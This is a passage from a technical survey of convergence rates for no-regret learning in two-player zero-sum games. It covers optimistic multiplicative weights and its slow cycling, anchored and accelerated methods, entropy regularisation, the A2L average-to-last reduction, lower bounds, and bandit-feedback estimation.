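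The guarantee for the average comes from an inequality that Cai and colleagues adapt from Wei and colleagues. Compare the players with any fixed pair of strategies. In each round, η times their combined regret is at most the fall in a potential, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that fixed pair plus a small correction. When the rounds are added up, everything cancels except the starting potential. From uniform strategies this is about ln d₁ + ln d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the players' numbers of actions, so the gap of the average strategies after T rounds is at most about

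ln(d₁d₂) / (ηT).

With two actions each and η = 1/8, this bound is about 0.001 after 10,000 rounds, compared with 0.024 for ordinary multiplicative weights. With a thousand actions each, it is only ten times larger. Cai and colleagues note that each player's regret is still only of order log T outside zero-sum games.

### Convergence in each separate game

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that the current strategies converge if the game has a unique equilibrium and the step size is small enough. In their proof, the divergence from equilibrium falls until play is close to the equilibrium, where the update is locally stable.

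The assumption of a unique equilibrium is harder to remove for optimistic multiplicative weights than for optimistic gradient. Optimistic gradient slows down only near an equilibrium, but multiplicative weights also slows down near the boundary of the simplex, because an action with probability 10⁻⁹ stays rare for a long time even after it has become the better choice. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) proves that this slowdown can't prevent play from eventually converging to an equilibrium. The theorem doesn't require a unique equilibrium and covers all smooth convex-concave problems on the simplex, with a constant step size below 1/(3L), but it gives no rate. Orabona also points out that a 2019 proof by Mertikopoulos and co-authors seems to fail at the boundary.

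Wei and colleagues did prove a rate, again for games with a unique equilibrium. With a step size of at most 1/8, the gap after T rounds is of order

C exp(−T/C),

which is linear convergence. The constant C depends on δ, the smallest positive probability in the equilibrium, and is at least of order exp(1/δ). For δ = 0.01 that is about 10⁴³, so the bound guarantees nothing in any realistic number of rounds. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, removed a leading factor of exp(1/δ) from the bound for games with a unique interior equilibrium. They also proved that the remaining dependence on δ is the best possible in general.

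Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, study language models trained on human preferences, where the two players choose responses and the payoff is how often people prefer one response to the other. Instead of assuming a unique equilibrium, they assume that some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. The gap then falls at a linear rate after a burn-in phase. The rate still depends on the game, although its dependence is exponentially better than in Wei and colleagues' result. The assumption is demanding, since a single response that loses to every other response more than half the time violates it.

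### A two-action game in which play overshoots

It could have been that the huge constants were a weakness of the proofs. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, showed that they were not, or at least that no analysis could remove the dependence on the game. Their example is this game, where the entries are the row player's losses and δ is a small positive number:

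| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

Let x be the probability of row 1 and y the probability of column 1. The only equilibrium is x* = 1/(1 + δ) and y* = 1/(2 + 2δ), so the row player almost always plays row 1 and the column player mixes almost evenly. Two differences drive the dynamics:

- Row 1 loses (1 + δ)y − 1/2 more than row 2.
- Column 1 wins (1 + δ)x − 1 more than column 2.

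The second difference can be as low as −1 but never higher than δ, so the column player can learn quickly that column 1 is bad but only very slowly that it is good.

The table shows play for δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1 from a uniform start. The numbers are approximate and come from treating the small steps as continuous motion, with a correction for the optimistic term.

| Round | x | y | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
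| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 130 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| 2,600 | within 10⁻²⁹ of 1 | 0.49 | 0.005 |
| 5,100 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| 5,200 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.48 |

In the first phase, x is below x*, so column 2 is better and y falls. This makes row 1 better, and x rises until it reaches x* after about 130 rounds. The gap is now tiny, and an observer might conclude that the players have converged.

In the second phase, column 1 is better than column 2 by at most 0.01 per round, so the column player needs about 2,500 rounds to bring y back up to y*. Row 1 remains the better row throughout, so the row player keeps shifting probability to it. By the end, the probability of row 2 is below 10⁻²⁹.

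The third phase begins when y passes y*. Row 2 is now the better row, and a row player who moved slightly towards it would stop y from rising. But the row player's strategy depends on total losses since round 1, and row 1's total is still lower by about 680. Each new round can reduce this lead by at most about 0.5, so x stays above x* for at least another 1,200 rounds, and in fact for about 2,500. Meanwhile y climbs to 0.92. When x falls, the gap reaches almost 0.5, about twice its value in round 1. By about round 5,250 the players are nearly back where they started, and a slightly smaller lap begins.

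Counting the latest loss twice hardly helps, because one extra loss is negligible next to a lead of 680. The average strategies still perform well throughout, and even at round 5,100 the regret bound limits their gap to about 0.003.

If δ is ten times smaller, the second and third phases last ten times as long, but the gap still rises to nearly 0.5. The formal theorem proves only that, for every small enough δ, the gap is at least some constant c in some round later than a constant times 1/(ηδ). Following the proof for multiplicative weights gives a c of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ and requires δ to be around one in a million or less. This rules out a uniform rate because c does not shrink with δ, but c is far smaller than the gap that actually occurs.

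### Which algorithms the theorem covers

Cai and colleagues call an algorithm forgetful if old losses quickly stop affecting its play. Their theorem covers optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader, which is not forgetful because it always works from the sum of all past losses. They verify its conditions for four types of regulariser:

- negative entropy, which gives optimistic multiplicative weights
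- squared length
- the log-barrier, minus the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities
- the Tsallis entropies, a family built from powers of the probabilities.

They also extend the result to larger games by duplicating actions.

The squared-length case is the most informative, because optimistic gradient uses the same regulariser and avoids the problem. The two methods differ in how they handle the boundary. Follow-the-regularised-leader keeps the whole sum of losses and projects only to find the strategy to play. The sum can therefore keep growing after x reaches 1, and later losses must cancel the excess before x can fall below 1. Optimistic gradient projects its base strategy in every round and continues from the projected point, so no excess builds up.

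In the game with δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, suppose an optimistic gradient player has x = 1 when y passes y*. Then x returns to x* in only about 30 rounds, and y overshoots by about 0.01. With the other three regularisers, strategies never reach the boundary, so projection never discards anything. Writing those algorithms as mirror descent gives exactly the same play and the same slow convergence.

Better predictions would not solve the problem either. In *Online Appendix for Separation of non-ergodic uniform convergence rates for regularized learning*, Cai, Farina and colleagues extend the theorem to players who use the current round's loss as their prediction, which means knowing the opponent's move in advance. The extension also covers step sizes that shrink over time, provided each loss keeps the step size of its own round and the step sizes sum to infinity. It does not cover players who apply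 a new, smaller step size to their entire history. The 2024 paper conjectures that these players have the same problem, and in its experiments with adaptive step sizes, the cycles were smaller but took longer.

Slow convergence may occur even if only one player has a long memory. In Grand-Clément's experiments, it still seemed to occur when optimistic multiplicative weights was paired with a gradient method. Similarly, in software for solving poker, regret matching⁺, which corresponds to projected gradient descent, performs far better than the older regret matching, which corresponds to follow-the-regularised-leader, although their regret guarantees are similar.

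### A fixed game or a fixed round

As with optimistic gradient, the linear rate is compatible with the constant lower bound because the rate holds for a fixed game as T grows, while the lower bound concerns the worst game for a given T.

With δ fixed at 0.01, play converges. Each lap takes about 5,000 rounds, and the first removes about 5% of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equilibrium. At this pace, the gap settles below 0.01 after several hundred thousand rounds, far sooner than the 10⁴³ in the general bound. But for any given round, some δ makes the gap in that round large. At round 1,000,000, for example, players in the game with δ = 0.00005 are still in the third phase of their first lap, and the gap is above 0.4.

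For optimistic gradient, the worst gap over all games still shrinks like 1/√T. For optimistic multiplicative weights it does not shrink at all.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues explain the slow laps by looking at the players' accumulated payoffs instead of their probabilities. In these coordinates, the divergence from equilibrium behaves like an energy, which ordinary multiplicative weights increases in each round and the optimistic version decreases. The size of the decrease depends on the curvature of the energy function, which is almost flat where the probabilities are near the boundary. In the game with δ = 0.01, nearly all the decrease in the first lap happens in the roughly 260 rounds when x is below x*, and almost none in the other 5,000.

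### Best, random and last iterates come apart

The small gap in the second phase suggests that the algorithm might do well by a weaker standard. In 2025, Cai and colleagues proved that it does, and that the three kinds of iterate convergence differ sharply. These results also appear in *Operations Research* as *Separation of Nonergodic Uniform Convergence Rates for Regularized Learning in Games*. The uniform rates are:

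| Notion | Optimistic gradient | Optimistic multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Last-iterate | T^(-1/2) or faster | no rate: constant gap |
| Random-iterate | T^(-1/2) or faster | no faster than 1/log T |
| Best-iterate | T^(-1/2) or faster | T^(-1/6) or faster, for 2×2 games with an interior equilibrium |

The negative results already hold for 2×2 games with an interior equilibrium. For random iterates, the proof shows that a block of about 1/δ bad rounds starts after at most (1/δ) log(1/δ) rounds, so at least a 1/log T share of rounds is bad. The logarithm may be an artifact of the proof, since in the calculation above the second and third phases are about equally long however small δ is, and the gap averaged over the first 5,100 rounds is about 0.13. The limit on the random-iterate rate of follow-the-regularised-leader depends on the regulariser. With the squared Euclidean norm there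 is no rate, and with the log-barrier the rate can't be faster than T^(-1/2).

The best-iterate proof combines two bounds. The gap is at most 2δ at the end of the first phase, and the average gap over T rounds is at most of order T^(-1/4) δ^(-1/2), which is useful when δ is not too small. The smaller of the two bounds is largest when δ is about T^(-1/6), which gives a rate of order T^(-1/6). Lazarsfeld and colleagues have since improved this to T^(-1/2), up to logarithmic factors, still only for 2×2 games.

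A good best iterate is of limited use to uncoupled players because they would have to recognise it, and each player sees only one of the two terms whose difference is the gap. It may also be far from the equilibrium. Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that no uniform best-iterate rate exists if distance is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence or by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In the game with δ = 0.01, the gap is below 0.01 from about round 130 to round 1,000, but y stays at least 0.3 from its equilibrium value throughout.

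## How exact feedback allows a 1/T rate

The current strategies of optimistic gradient converge at a uniform rate of only 1/√T. Those of optimistic multiplicative weights have no uniform rate, although their averages converge at log(d)/T. Since 2020, researchers have found several ways to make the current strategies converge at 1/T or close to it. These methods pull the players back towards their starting strategies, add a regulariser to the game, or have the players use their own running averages as strategies.

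### Anchoring to the starting point

In 1967, Halpern studied maps that never increase the distance between two points. A rotation is one example, and applying it over and over moves a point around the centre for ever. Halpern's iteration also mixes in the starting point u₀ at every step, with a weight that shrinks over time. With the weights now in use, it is

u_{k+1} = (1/(k+2)) u₀ + ((k+1)/(k+2)) T(u_k).

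Suppose T is a quarter turn about the origin and u₀ is (1, 0). Applying T alone gives (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and then repeats. Halpern's iteration gives (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1/3) and (0, 0), which are the running averages of the first sequence. Multiplying the update by k + 2 shows that Halpern's iterates are such running averages for every linear map. For nonlinear maps the iteration differs from the running average, but it still converges if the map has a fixed point.

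Finding the right rate took 50 years. Proofs from 2007 and 2011 showed that the distance between u_k and T(u_k) falls at least as fast as 1/log k and 1/√k, respectively. In 2017 Lieder proved a 1/k rate with a computer-generated argument. *Halpern Iteration for Near-Optimal and Parameter-Free Monotone Inclusion* (Diakonikolas, 2020) replaced this argument with a short proof of the same rate that needs only elementary algebra.

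Matrix games don't fit this theory directly, because an ordinary gradient step can increase distances. For the step z − (2/L)F(z) to be safe, F must satisfy

⟨F(z) − F(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ (1/L) ‖F(z) − F(z′)‖²,

and in a matrix game the left side is always zero. Diakonikolas therefore anchored the proximal point method, which never increases distances, and approximated each of its steps with an inner loop of gradient steps. This gives a rate of 1/k up to a logarithmic factor.

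Yoon and Ryu (2021), in *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, removed the logarithm and the inner loop by anchoring extragradient instead:

1. z_{k+½} = z_k + (z₀ − z_k)/(k+2) − αF(z_k)
2. z_{k+1} = z_k + (z₀ − z_k)/(k+2) − αF(z_{k+½})

Their proof for unconstrained problems (with a step size α that decreases slightly over time) uses the potential

V_k = a_k ‖F(z_k)‖² + (k+1) ⟨F(z_k), z_k − z₀⟩,

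where a_k = α(k+1)(k+2)/2. They show that V_k never increases. The second term may be negative, but monotonicity limits how negative. If z* is an equilibrium at distance D from the start, then ⟨F(z_k), z_k − z*⟩ ≥ 0, so the inner product in V_k is at least ⟨F(z_k), z* − z₀⟩, which is at least −D‖F(z_k)‖. Therefore

a_k ‖F(z_k)‖² ≤ V₀ + (k+1) D ‖F(z_k)‖.

The coefficient on the left grows like k² and the one on the right like k, so ‖F(z_k)‖ falls at least as fast as 1/k. With the paper's best step sizes, it is at most about 5.2LD/k. For plain extragradient, the corresponding argument shows only that ‖F(z_k)‖ never increases, which gives a 1/√k rate.

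This does not contradict the 1/√T lower bound for stationary methods, because the weight of the anchor changes from step to step.

### Accelerated optimistic gradient

Anchored extragradient still needs two gradients per step, so its regret can grow in proportion to T, just like that of plain extragradient. Cai and Zheng (2023), in *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Monotone Games*, fixed this by anchoring optimistic gradient. They call the result accelerated optimistic gradient. As before, the players keep base strategies z_k and play separate strategies w_k:

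1. Play w_{k+1} = Π[z_k − ηF(w_k) + (z₁ − z_k)/(k+1)].
2. Observe the new gradient F(w_{k+1}).
3. Update the base strategies to z_{k+1} = Π[z_k − ηF(w_{k+1}) + (z₁ − z_k)/(k+1)].

Apart from the pull towards z₁, this is optimistic gradient. Each player needs only its own gradient, its own starting strategy and the round number.

The potential for this method has two extra ingredients. One is a correction term for the difference between the gradients at the base strategies and at the last strategies played, and the other accounts for the part of the gradient that the constraints block. This potential can increase, but only by a multiple of the squared residual in that round (the length of the part of the gradient that the constraints leave unblocked). If the residual falls like 1/t, its squares fall like 1/t² and have a finite sum, so the increases do not spoil the argument. Cai and Zheng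 make this precise by induction and show that the duality gap after T rounds is at most

55D²/(ηT),

where D is now the diameter of the set of strategy pairs (2 for two simplices) and η can be as large as 1/(√6 L). The bound holds in every round from the second onwards.

For matching pennies with η = 0.1, this guarantees a gap of 0.01 after 220,000 rounds, compared with 26 million for the bound on optimistic gradient. The next table repeats the earlier experiment with stakes of ν for the accelerated method, starting from (0.8, 0.5). The values are approximate and give ν times the distance to equilibrium.

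| Stakes ν | After 100 rounds | After 10,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.00030 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.00017 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 | 0.0030 | 0.00057 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.001 | 0.00030 | 0.00029 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

The worst value over all possible stakes is about 6/t after t rounds. The worst entries for optimistic gradient in the same columns were 0.18, 0.018 and 0.0018.

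Anchoring improves the worst case over all games but loses the linear convergence in each separate game. With stakes of 1 (the first row), the accelerated method has only reached 0.0003 after 10,000 rounds, whereas optimistic gradient was within 3 × 10⁻²³ of equilibrium. To reach a gap of one in a million in ordinary matching pennies, optimistic gradient needs about 2,500 rounds and the accelerated method about 3 million. The accelerated method is slower here because the anchor keeps pulling the players towards a strategy that is not an equilibrium, so their distance from equilibrium shrinks no faster than the anchor's weight.

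### Regularising the game

The pull towards z₁ has the same effect as adding a small loss to the game, proportional to the squared distance from z₁ and shrinking like 1/t. A simpler version of this idea adds a loss of fixed strength. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, change the row player's loss to

xᵀAy − τH(x) + τH(y),

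where H(x) = −Σ x_i ln x_i is the entropy and τ > 0 is the strength of the regularisation. Entropy is largest for the uniform strategy, so both players now have a reason to randomise more.

The new game has exactly one equilibrium, even if the original had many. At this equilibrium, the row player plays action i with probability proportional to exp(−(Ay)_i/τ). Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium and use it to model players who perceive their payoffs imperfectly.

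In ordinary multiplicative weights, an action's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(−η × loss). The only change in the regularised game is that the players first raise the old probability to the power 1 − ητ, which moves the distribution slightly towards uniform. The influence of a loss from s rounds ago is therefore multiplied by (1 − ητ)^s, which makes the rule forgetful, a property that optimistic multiplicative weights lacks.

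Cen and colleagues combine this with an optimistic correction that needs one gradient per round. For step sizes up to about 1/4, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the regularised equilibrium after t rounds is at most

(1 − ητ)^t (ln d₁ + ln d₂).

This linear rate has no hidden constant that depends on the game. In the previous section's two-action game with δ = 0.01, the players needed about 5,000 rounds with η = 0.1 to remove 5% of the divergence from equilibrium. With τ = 0.01, the same number of rounds removes more than 99% of it.

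However, the divergence is now measured from the regularised equilibrium (x, y), which is generally not an equilibrium of the original game. Since x minimises the row player's regularised loss against y, switching to any x′ lowers the original loss by at most τ(H(x) − H(x′)). Entropy lies between 0 and ln d₁, so this gain is at most τ ln d₁. The same argument holds for the column player, so the duality gap in the original game is at most τ ln(d₁d₂). In the example, the regularised equilibrium is at about (0.988, 0.451) instead of (0.990, 0.495). Its gap is 0.0014, compared with the general bound of 0.014. If the players keep τ = 0.01, their gap will settle at 0.0014 instead of converging to 0.

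To reach a gap of ε, the players need τ to be of order ε/log d, and then the linear rate gives convergence in about log(d) · log(1/ε)/ε rounds. This is a rate of log(T)/T, up to the factor of log d. But the players must choose τ for a particular T. For T = 1,000,000 and η = 0.1, a suitable τ is about 0.00014. By round 10,000, the guaranteed reduction in divergence is only 13%, and if play continues past round 1,000,000, nothing guarantees further improvement. As explained in the first section, a guarantee for a single, known final round is easy to get without these methods.

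To remedy this, τ can shrink during play. Cai and colleagues (2025), in their paper on turning average-iterate into last-iterate convergence, report that this gives an anytime rate of only T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. They credit the result to *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2023), which studies a broader class of games. The difficulty is that the regularised equilibrium moves as τ changes. If τ falls slowly, this equilibrium stays far from the true one for longer, and if τ falls quickly, the players converge too slowly to keep up with it.

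I don't think this should count heavily against decaying regularisers in general, since anchoring is one and reaches 1/T.

 The T^(−1/4) rate is an upper bound for one kind of schedule with one kind of regulariser.

Halving τ at the end of each block of rounds looks more promising. Cen and colleagues suggest such a schedule and call it a straightforward generalisation, but Cai and colleagues say it is unclear whether it would give a guarantee in every round. Their doubt seems justified, because the bound on the duality gap starts each block at a multiple of 1/τ. With η = 0.1 and τ = 0.001, it takes about 76,000 rounds to cancel that factor, and until then the bound guarantees almost nothing.

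### Playing the running average

In the same 2025 paper, Cai and colleagues present a reduction called A2L (average to last). It takes any learning algorithm whose average strategies converge and turns it into one whose current strategies converge at the same rate. Each player runs the original algorithm internally and does the following in round t:

1. Get the next strategy x^t from the internal algorithm.
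2. Play the running average x̄^t = (x¹ + … + x^t)/t.
3. Observe the payoff vector ū^t and compute u^t = t·ū^t − (u¹ + … + u^{t−1}).
4. Pass u^t to the internal algorithm.

The method depends on the third step, which gives the internal algorithm the payoffs its actions would have earned against the opponent's internal strategy. The opponent never played that strategy, but the player can compute the payoffs because the opponent also plays a running average.

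The proof is by induction. In round 1 the average is just the first strategy, so each player observes the correct vector. Suppose that all vectors up to round t − 1 were correct. The internal algorithms have then received exactly what they would have received if the players had used them directly, so they produce the same strategies x^t and y^t. The column player plays the average of y¹, …, y^t. Because payoffs are linear, the row player observes

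ū^t = Aȳ^t = (Ay¹ + … + Ay^t)/t.

Multiplying by t and subtracting the earlier vectors Ay¹, …, Ay^{t−1} leaves Ay^t, the vector the row player's algorithm needs. The same argument works for the column player.

As an example, suppose the internal algorithms follow the cycle from the first section, in which two players of matching pennies never get closer to equilibrium. Each strategy pair in the table lists the row player's probability of heads, then the column player's. The vectors list the row player's losses for heads and tails.

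| Round | Internal strategies | Strategies played | Row player observes | Row player recovers | Gap of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.8) | (0.65, 0.65) | (0.65, 0.35) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.3 |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0 |

In round 2, for example, the row player computes the column player's internal probability of heads as 2 × 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.8. The internal strategies keep cycling, but the players' actual strategies reach the equilibrium in round 4.

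Cai and colleagues apply A2L to optimistic multiplicative weights. The previous section's bound on the gap of its average strategies then holds for the strategies in play. With a step size η of at most 1/2, the gap in every round T satisfies

Gap(x̄^T, ȳ^T) ≤ ln(d₁d₂)/(ηT).

With 1,000 actions per player and η = 1/2, this guarantees a gap of 0.01 after about 2,800 rounds. For accelerated optimistic gradient, L can be as large as 1,000 in such a game, and guaranteeing the same gap then takes about 54 million rounds. A2L also keeps the strategies that players actually play from cycling slowly, as they do under optimistic multiplicative weights. In the game with δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, it cuts the gap at round 5,100 from 0.43 to at most 0.003.

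Anchoring and A2L are similar for linear maps. Halpern's iteration computes the running average of a linear map's orbit without storing a separate average, while A2L computes a running average explicitly. The two methods differ for nonlinear maps, which matters for some of the objections below.

### Regret against the best response in every round

Dynamic regret is more demanding than ordinary regret because it compares a player with the best response in each round. No algorithm can keep it low against every opponent. If the opponent in matching pennies shows heads or tails at random, the player loses 1/2 per round on average, while someone who knew each coin in advance would lose nothing. The dynamic regret after T rounds is about T/2.

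A player's loss relative to its best response in a round is at most the duality gap in that round. If both players use an algorithm that keeps the gap below C/t in every round t, each player's dynamic regret is therefore at most about C(1 + ln T). Cai and Zheng used this argument to obtain the first logarithmic dynamic regret bound for a no-regret algorithm, whereas the rate of optimistic gradient gives √T. A2L reduces C from a polynomial in d to a multiple of log d. A regularised game with τ tuned to a known horizon gives no such bound, because its guarantee does not cover earlier rounds.

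### Objections to A2L

One could object that A2L only relabels average-iterate convergence. Whether this matters depends on why one wants last-iterate convergence. A2L fully addresses the concern that an opponent can exploit the current strategy during learning, because the players draw their actions from the averages. It doesn't help when the concern is that neural networks are hard to average. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that extragradient and optimistic gradient don't need averages.

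For strategies stored as tables, little extra memory is needed. The sum of the earlier recovered vectors is (t − 1)ū^{t−1}, so a player needs to remember only its running average, the last observed vector and the state of the internal algorithm. This fits within the storage limit that Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim imposed on strongly uncoupled players.

A2L also depends on linear payoffs. Suppose a player's loss were the square of the opponent's choice, and the opponent's internal choices were 0 and then 1. In round 2 the opponent would play their average, 0.5, and the player would observe a loss of 0.25. The player would then recover 2 × 0.25 − 0 = 0.5 instead of the correct value, 1. Payoffs are linear in matrix games and in polymatrix games, where each player plays matrix games against its neighbours in a network. Cai and Zheng's method also works for general convex-concave games, whose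 payoffs need not be linear.

The most serious objection to A2L is that both players must use it and start in the same round. They need not communicate during play, and their internal algorithms may differ, although the log(d)/T rate relies on both using optimistic multiplicative weights. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies does not use A2L and shows heads with probability 0.6 for two rounds and 0.9 in the third. The row player then recovers a loss of 3 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.6 = 1.5 for heads, although no loss in the game exceeds 1. The distortion grows over time, and by round 1,000 a change of 0.001 in the observed loss moves the recovered loss by about 1. Errors in the observations grow in the same way, which is why A2L needs long estimation phases when players see only realised payoffs.

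Cai and colleagues reply that a player can track its own regret. If everyone follows A2L with optimistic multiplicative weights, regret grows at most logarithmically. A player whose regret exceeds this limit knows that someone is not following the procedure and can switch to a standard algorithm, which has regret of order √T against any opponent. In matching pennies with η = 1/2, the limit after 10,000 rounds is about 28, so the player loses little before switching.

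This protects the player's payoff but doesn't restore convergence. If the opponent uses another sensible learning rule, or starts one round late, both players may end up running standard no-regret algorithms that cycle. An opponent who deviates without raising the player's regret above the limit also never triggers the switch.

Accelerated optimistic gradient has a similar safeguard. Each player adds up the squared changes in its own gradient and reduces its step size once the total exceeds 4500πD²L². Cai and Zheng prove that the total never exceeds this threshold if all players use the method, and that regret is of order √T against any opponent. The threshold is high. In matching pennies it is about 57,000, and the gradient's squared change is at most 2 per round, so any opponent needs more than 28,000 rounds to push the total past it.

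### Why 1/T is the limit, and for which games

The lower bounds concern first-order methods, which learn about the matrix only through the products Ay and Aᵀx. Ouyang and Xu (2018), in *Lower complexity bounds of first-order methods for convex-concave bilinear saddle-point problems*, proved that for any such method there is a problem in which the duality gap after t steps is at least

0.85 ‖A‖ R_X R_Y / (4t + 9).

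Here ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A, and the players choose points from balls of radius R_X and R_Y. The method may use past information in any way, and its output may differ from the points at which it collects information. The bound therefore applies to averages as well as to any choice of last iterate.

Yoon and Ryu similarly proved that in unconstrained bilinear games, the gradient norm after k steps is at least about LD/k in the worst case. Their anchored method is therefore within a factor of about five of the optimum, or ten if one counts gradient evaluations instead of steps.

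Both bounds hold only when the game is large compared with the number of rounds. For arbitrary first-order methods, Ouyang and Xu's bound requires t < m/4 − 2, where t is the number of rounds and m is the smaller dimension of the matrix. It covers the first 247 rounds when m = 1,000 and none when m = 10. Yoon and Ryu's bound for k rounds requires a dimension of at least 3k + 2 for general deterministic first-order methods, or k + 2 for methods that only combine past gradients linearly.

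Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose the players of a d × d game agree in advance to play their first action in round 1, their second in round 2, and so on. The row player then observes one column of A per round, and the column player observes one row. After d rounds both know all of A, so each can solve the game privately and play an optimal strategy from then on. Their gap is at most 1 for d rounds and zero afterwards, so it never exceeds d/t. This arrangement clearly violates the spirit of uncoupled learning. The storage limit of Daskalakis and colleagues excludes it, but the looser definition in most later papers does not obviously do so.

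The lower bounds therefore show that no first-order method can guarantee a rate faster than 1/T with a constant that does not depend on the size of the game. They do not rule out a faster rate as T grows when the number of actions is fixed. Compared with reconstructing the matrix, the log(d)/T rate also looks like more than an improvement in constants. With 1,000 actions, players who reconstruct the matrix may have a gap of 1 until round 1,000, while A2L guarantees a gap below 0.03 by then.

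The strategy sets also differ, since neither lower bound uses simplices. The largest ball that fits inside a simplex with d actions has a radius of about 1/d, and ‖A‖ is at most d for payoffs between 0 and 1. Placing Ouyang and Xu's balls inside the simplices would therefore give a lower bound of order 1/(dT) at best, far below the upper bound of log(d)/T. As of September 2026, Zhang still gave 1/t as the rate of accelerated methods with exact gradients.

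## The first rates from observed payoffs alone

The 1/T methods all need the exact expected payoff of every action. Under bandit feedback, a player has to estimate the payoffs it does not see, and its estimates are worst for the actions it rarely takes. The rate for uncoupled players with this feedback improved from t^(-1/8) in 2023 to t^(-1/5) by 2025.

### Estimating payoffs from one action per round

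The standard way to estimate the missing payoffs is importance weighting. If the row player takes action i, which it had probability x_i of choosing, and observes a loss σ, it estimates the loss of action i as σ/x_i and the loss of every other action as 0. Each estimate is far off, but action i's estimate is σ/x_i with probability x_i and 0 otherwise, so its mean is the true expected loss ℓ_i = (Ay)_i.

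The mean of the squared estimate is x_i · E[σ²]/x_i², where E[σ²] is the average squared loss when the player takes action i. The variance is therefore

E[σ²]/x_i − ℓ_i²,

which grows without limit as x_i approaches zero. In matching pennies, σ is 0 or 1, so σ² = σ and the variance is ℓ_i/x_i − ℓ_i². Against a fair coin, it is 0.75 for a player who shows heads half the time and 49.75 for one who shows heads 1% of the time. The second player's estimate for heads is 100 in one round out of 200, and 0 in all the others.

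These jumps badly disturb multiplicative weights near the boundary of the simplex. With η = 0.1, an estimate of 100 multiplies the weight of heads by e^(-10), so its probability falls from 1% to about one in two million. Losses on tails then raise it again over roughly the next 200 rounds, until the next jump.

The noisy estimates add little to regret, because they belong to actions that the player rarely takes. If the mean square of each estimate is weighted by the probability x_i of its action, the x_i cancels and the sum is at most d, the number of actions. EXP3, the bandit version of multiplicative weights, therefore has regret of order √(dT log d). Convergence is harder to prove because the analysis uses an estimate of the loss of the equilibrium strategy x*. The mean square of that estimate is the sum of x*_i² E[σ²]/x_i over all actions, which can be very large if x* gives substantial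 probability to an action that the player almost never takes.

### Optimal regret makes players react to noise

Even players with better feedback can fail to converge if they see random actions instead of mixed strategies. Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, studied players who observe the action their opponent actually took, which is more than bandit feedback reveals. The games have two actions per player and a single equilibrium in which both players randomise, as in matching pennies, but they need not be zero-sum. The players' strategies cannot converge to equilibrium with probability 1 if both learning rules have these properties:

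- Optimal regret: after t rounds, regret is at most of order √t against any opponent.
- Mean-based: the strategy in round t depends only on t and on how often the opponent has taken each action so far.
- Monotone: in any given round, the probability of heads either never falls or never rises as the opponent's past frequency of heads increases. The direction may change between rounds.

Multiplicative weights with a step size of 1/√t satisfies all of these conditions.

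To see why they conflict with convergence, suppose the column player of matching pennies tosses a fair coin for a long time and then shows heads in the last s of t rounds. While the coin is fair, the row player loses 1/2 per round on average, whatever its strategy. In the last s rounds, it would lose nothing by always showing tails, but loses s/2 if it keeps randomising equally. To keep its regret below c√t, it must therefore change its strategy by the time s is slightly more than 2c√t. These rounds raise the overall frequency of heads by only about c/√t. Since a mean-based player responds only to that frequency, it must change its strategy by a fixed amount in response to a shift of order 1/√t. A fair coin produces shifts of this size by chance, so the player also changes its strategy when the opponent is playing the equilibrium.

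If the row player uses multiplicative weights with a step size of 1/√t against an opponent who flips a fair coin, the row player's log-odds of heads in round t are approximately a standard normal random variable. In about 32% of cases, whether in round 10,000 or round 10^12, the row player shows heads with probability below 0.27 or above 0.73.

Muthukumar and colleagues extend the theorem to rules that give extra weight to a fixed number of recent rounds, including optimistic multiplicative weights, which does converge in every matrix game when feedback is exact. They also cover common step sizes that adapt to the data, and they conjecture that the monotonicity condition is unnecessary.

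The argument suggests that a learner could converge by either forgetting old rounds or accepting more regret. With a step size of t^(-a), where a > 1/2, the random swings in the log-odds shrink like t^(1/2 − a), but worst-case regret rises to order t^a. The theorem does not strictly apply to EXP3, whose estimates also depend on the player's own random actions, so it is not a lower bound for bandit learners.

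### Mirror descent with entropy and a cap on the estimates

The first algorithm with a proven rate uses both ways out. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, start from multiplicative weights and add the entropy regularisation described in the previous section. In round t, each player does the following:

1. Draw an action i from the current strategy x and observe the loss σ.
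2. Estimate the loss of action i as σ/(x_i + β), and of every other action as 0.
3. Add τ ln x_j to the estimate for each action j.
4. Take a mirror descent step of size η, keeping every probability at or above a floor of order 1/(dt²).

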